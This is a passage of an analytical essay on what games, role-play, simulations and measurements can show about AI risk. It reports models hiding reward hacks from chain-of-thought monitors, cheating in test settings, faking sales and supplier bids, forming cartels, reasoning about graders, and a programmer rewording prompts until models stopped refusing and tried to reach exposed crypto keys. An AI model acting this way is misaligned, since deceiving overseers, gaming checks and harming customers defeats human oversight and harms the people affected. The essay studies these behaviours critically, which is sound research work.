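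Designers can reply that a game, like a thought experiment or a computer simulation, can show what would happen if certain assumptions held, without reporting on anything real. The payoff table for two AI laboratories is fictional too, but if we accept its numbers and assume that each laboratory wants the highest payoff, it follows that both will cut their safety work. Readers who reject that conclusion have to say which assumption is wrong.

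A single imagined case can also counter a claim that something is impossible. If someone says that any sufficiently clever machine would choose a worthy goal, Bostrom only has to give a consistent description of one that wouldn't.

In a film, somebody has to decide what happens, but a game's rules can surprise even the people who wrote them. Avin found this when a player of the Civilization mod had aggressive neighbours. His team knew every rule it had added, but not everything the rules would do together.

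The reply is less convincing when someone asks where the assumptions came from. In Universal Paperclips, nobody inspects the machine's goal, so a patient player is sure to collect all 100 units of trust. Suppose the supervisors inspected the machine before granting each unit, and each inspection had an independent 5% chance of exposing its goal. The machine's chance of getting all 100 units would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. With a 1% chance of exposure per inspection, the machine would get through 37% of the time, and with a 0.1% chance, it would get through 90% of the time.

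In this version, the fate of the world depends on how well people can detect a machine's real goal. Researchers have to study real systems to find out how well people can do this, because playing the game can't show it.

Players also usually can't see a game's assumptions, whereas a payoff table shows all its numbers. Designers could publish their main assumptions and let players change them. A player who set how often inspections happen, for example, would see how much the ending depends on that number.

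Yudkowsky would accept the choices Vinge made in his fiction as evidence of what Vinge expected, as long as people remember that Vinge may have made them for other reasons. A game about AI can similarly be evidence of what its designer believes, and those beliefs are more informative if the designer knows the subject well.

### A scripted failure and a measured one

In October 2026 Google described an unscripted failure in a training run. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts to score well without doing the task as intended. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that a penalty for these shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4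 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and produced no model that Google offers to the public.

| What Google measured | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions that go with hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Suspicious words were a proxy measure for shortcuts, and they became a worse one once training penalised them. Someone who counted only those words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts in a batch of tasks at the start, and this number rose by 26%, as the features associated with hacking did. At first, it would have mentioned 888 shortcuts and not mentioned 112. By the end, it would have taken 1,260 and not mentioned 459, about four times as many as at the start.

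The machine in Universal Paperclips also hides its intentions, holding back the HypnoDrones until it is ready. But Lantz fixed its goal and gave the game only one way forward, so playing it again would lead to the same release and provide no new evidence. Google's run could have gone differently. The penalty might have reduced the shortcuts as well as the talk about them, which would have given Google a reason to use it. Instead, Google cites the result to explain why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

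Only measurement can establish that a failure happens in real AI systems, how often, and under what conditions. Comparing measurements can also help identify the cause. In a similar run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate, so the penalty probably caused the drop. A game designer could write a machine that grows more secretive after each punishment, and could even copy the 36.4% figure, but players couldn't learn from the game whether punishment has that effect on real AI systems.

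The figures depend on someone's judgment about which solutions counted as shortcuts, and they might change with a different penalty or a larger model. The run doesn't show that Gemini 4 Argon hides its own shortcuts, much less that a model that hides shortcuts would take over a planet.

### When a language model plays Universal Paperclips

Universal Paperclips becomes a kind of experiment when a real model plays it. A programmer built a bot, PaperclipGPT, that described the game's screen to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and clicked the buttons GPT-4 chose. GPT-4 played terribly at first and sometimes kept raising and lowering the price of clips. It improved after the programmer made it weigh every option, plan five different actions at a time and write notes on what each one had done. About 40 minutes and 636,000 clips into one game, Hypno Harmonics became available, and GPT-4 soon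 bought it with no mention of whether it was right to influence customers with sound.

Human players buy Hypno Harmonics too, so this shows very little about GPT-4's values. The programmer then gave models a single screen from the game, told them that the factory was real, and in some versions replaced Hypno Harmonics with worse projects. One was to break into millions of cryptocurrency wallets, and another was to start a third world war, on the grounds that armies need paperclips. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet all chose every project on the first or second attempt. All three said, when asked why they had chosen the war, that they had known the factory wasn't real.

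To check this excuse, the programmer told the models that they now had a working command line and that a cryptocurrency exchange had left its customers' keys unprotected. In five trials each, GPT-4 and GPT-4o tried to reach the keys every time, while Claude refused every time. The three had behaved almost identically in the factory, so their choices there didn't help predict which of them would try to reach the keys.

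The test at the command line wasn't neutral either. The programmer had revised the prompt, leaving out words such as "hack" and demanding replies in the form of commands, until the two OpenAI models stopped refusing. Repeating one prompt five times shows how consistently a model responds to it, but Claude might have failed with a different wording. The models also had no more reason to believe the keys were real than to believe the factory was. All three models are now old, so the result is more useful as a warning about the method than as information about current AI.

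### From toy games to simulated shops

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) describe earlier chess and tic-tac-toe tests of this kind as toy settings. They built eight new settings, several of which resemble office work. In one, a sales agent short of its quota on the last day of the quarter can log a sale that doesn't count. In another, an email assistant can hide a message recommending that its user switch to a better assistant. In a third, a model has to summarize an article whose file is empty, and it can pass the check by inventing a summary.

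Every leading model the researchers tested exploited the rules at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and two Claude models did so least. The researchers also compared four pairs of open models before and after training that rewards a model for reasoning its way to correct answers. In all four pairs, the trained version exploited the rules more often, by 32% to 170%. These results are much better evidence about AI systems in general than one model's behaviour in one game.

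A model's behavior in one setting still isn't a reliable guide to its behavior in another. When the researchers explicitly told models not to use the exploit, invalid sales almost disappeared, but the instruction made much less difference in the coding tasks. An employer who had tested a model only on sales might be too confident about how it would behave when coding.

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and is scored on the money in the bank at the end. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average. In a version with competing machines, it formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Claude Opus 5 later averaged $11,182. During its runs, it invented bids from suppliers, broke agreements with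 rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Money gained this way counts toward the score just as honestly earned money does.

Models' skill in simulated shops has not carried over well to real ones. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* reports that two models earned more than a human in an earlier simulation, while Claude did much worse running a real shop. Futurism recounts that in December 2025, a kiosk Claude ran at the Wall Street Journal started with $1,000 and went broke after Claude ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. The tests used different versions of Claude, so they don't measure the gap precisely. But a real newsroom can present a shopkeeper with situations that few simulation designers would anticipate.

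Whether dishonesty carries over is harder to judge. TechRepublic cautions that the simulation doesn't prove Opus 5 would act the same way in a live business. To find out, researchers would have to run the same model with the same instructions in both settings and compare its conduct. Andon Labs has done part of this by putting AI in charge of a store in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, where it interviewed and hired people, according to AI Engineer (2026), a write-up of a talk by the company's Petersson. A real shop is a more convincing test, but it carries more moral risk because cheated customers would lose real money.

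### Models that notice the test

Petersson also described Claude Fable 5 considering whether to withhold a refund for a faulty item. It reasoned that the customer was simulated and so couldn't be harmed, AI Engineer reports. It might have refunded a real customer, or found another excuse not to. More worryingly, a model running a real shop might wrongly decide that its customers were simulated.

Researchers at Google DeepMind found that a model doesn't always behave better when it suspects a test. They examined Gemini 3.1 Pro in three artificial settings, including a game in which it had to guess a secret number from unreliable hints. Gemini could cheat by opening the file that contained the number, and it often did, even when the instructions said that giving up was fine. Across the three settings, it behaved unethically almost as often when it clearly reasoned that the situation was artificial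 as it did overall.

Gemini's behaviour was more closely linked to how it interpreted the purpose of the situation. It behaved better when it interpreted the situation as a test of its ethics or an attempt to trap it, and worse when it interpreted it as a puzzle to solve or a simulation to play along with. The researchers note that this association doesn't prove that Gemini's interpretation caused its behaviour.

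If a model behaved differently when it recognised a test, the test could make it look better or worse than it is in real use. In an invented example, two models each recognise a test half of the time, and neither ever mistakes real work for a test.

| | Cheats when it recognises a test | Cheats when it doesn't | Result of the test | Cheats at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A, which behaves for examiners** | 2% | 20% | 11% | 20% |
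| **Model B, which loves puzzles** | 40% | 10% | 25% | 10% |

A company that chose the model with the better test result would deploy the one that cheats twice as often in actual use. It could avoid this mistake by discarding every run in which the model recognised the test, but only if it could identify those runs.

Researchers usually search a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. In March 2026, OpenAI described a broader behavior that it calls metagaming, after the tabletop gaming term for using knowledge that one's character doesn't have. A metagaming model reasons about who might be grading or watching it instead of staying within the scenario. The share of alignment-test responses in which OpenAI's model o3 wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during part of its training, even though that part included no alignment tests. Metagaming seems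 to be much rarer in ordinary use, where OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies.

In one scenario, which tempts a model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the end of that training and o3's release, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model had come to act well for good reasons or had merely stopped writing about its graders. The second explanation is a serious possibility, since Google's training run shows that a model can stop mentioning something while still doing it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues likewise treat the few remarks about testing they found as a lower bound.

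Newer models still have this problem. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of Google's safety report, thezvi notes that Argon is much more aware of being tested than its predecessors, though the evidence is mixed on how much this affects the results. The review quotes Argon's reason for rejecting one hack: "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". Rejecting the hack was right, but this reason would not apply to a model that expected nobody to find out.

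### What role-play can show about institutions

People also act differently when they know they are playing a game. In a role-play about AI, the players know that nobody will lose a real election or company, and they can often guess what worries the organisers. A player may break a treaty to make the game more exciting, or keep it because the facilitator is watching. So role-play is uncertain evidence of how governments and companies would behave, even when the players work for them.

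Repeating a session under much the same rules, as with Intelligence Rising, doesn't show whether the rules or the players produced the outcome. If a game's rules lead to a race nine times out of ten whether the players are cautious or reckless, another race is no evidence of what the players are like.

A game's outcome is informative if different players would have been less likely to produce it. If reckless players break a treaty in 80% of games and trustworthy players in 20%, a broken treaty multiplies the odds that the players are reckless by four. Suppose the facilitator then privately asks every team whether it wants to cheat, and this suggestion raises the figure for trustworthy players to 60% but leaves reckless players at 80%. A broken treaty now multiplies the odds by only about 1.3. These percentages are invented and nobody knows the real ones, so it is hard to say how much a broken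 treaty in a game shows about real governments.

Organisers could learn more by changing one rule at a time. They might give a random half of their groups a treaty with compulsory inspections and the other half a treaty without them, then compare how many groups in each half end up in a race. The facilitators should be people who didn't write the rules and don't know which result the designers expect. If inspections helped under several designers' rules, and with civil servants as well as students, it would be reasonable to expect them to help outside the game too, though not by the same amount.

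Role-play can be useful without any of this if the players discover a question they can answer elsewhere. Suppose officials need to stop a dangerous AI system in the game, and nobody at the table knows who could legally order a laboratory to switch it off. They can look up the law afterwards. If nobody has that power, they have found a real gap in the law, whatever the rules of the game were.
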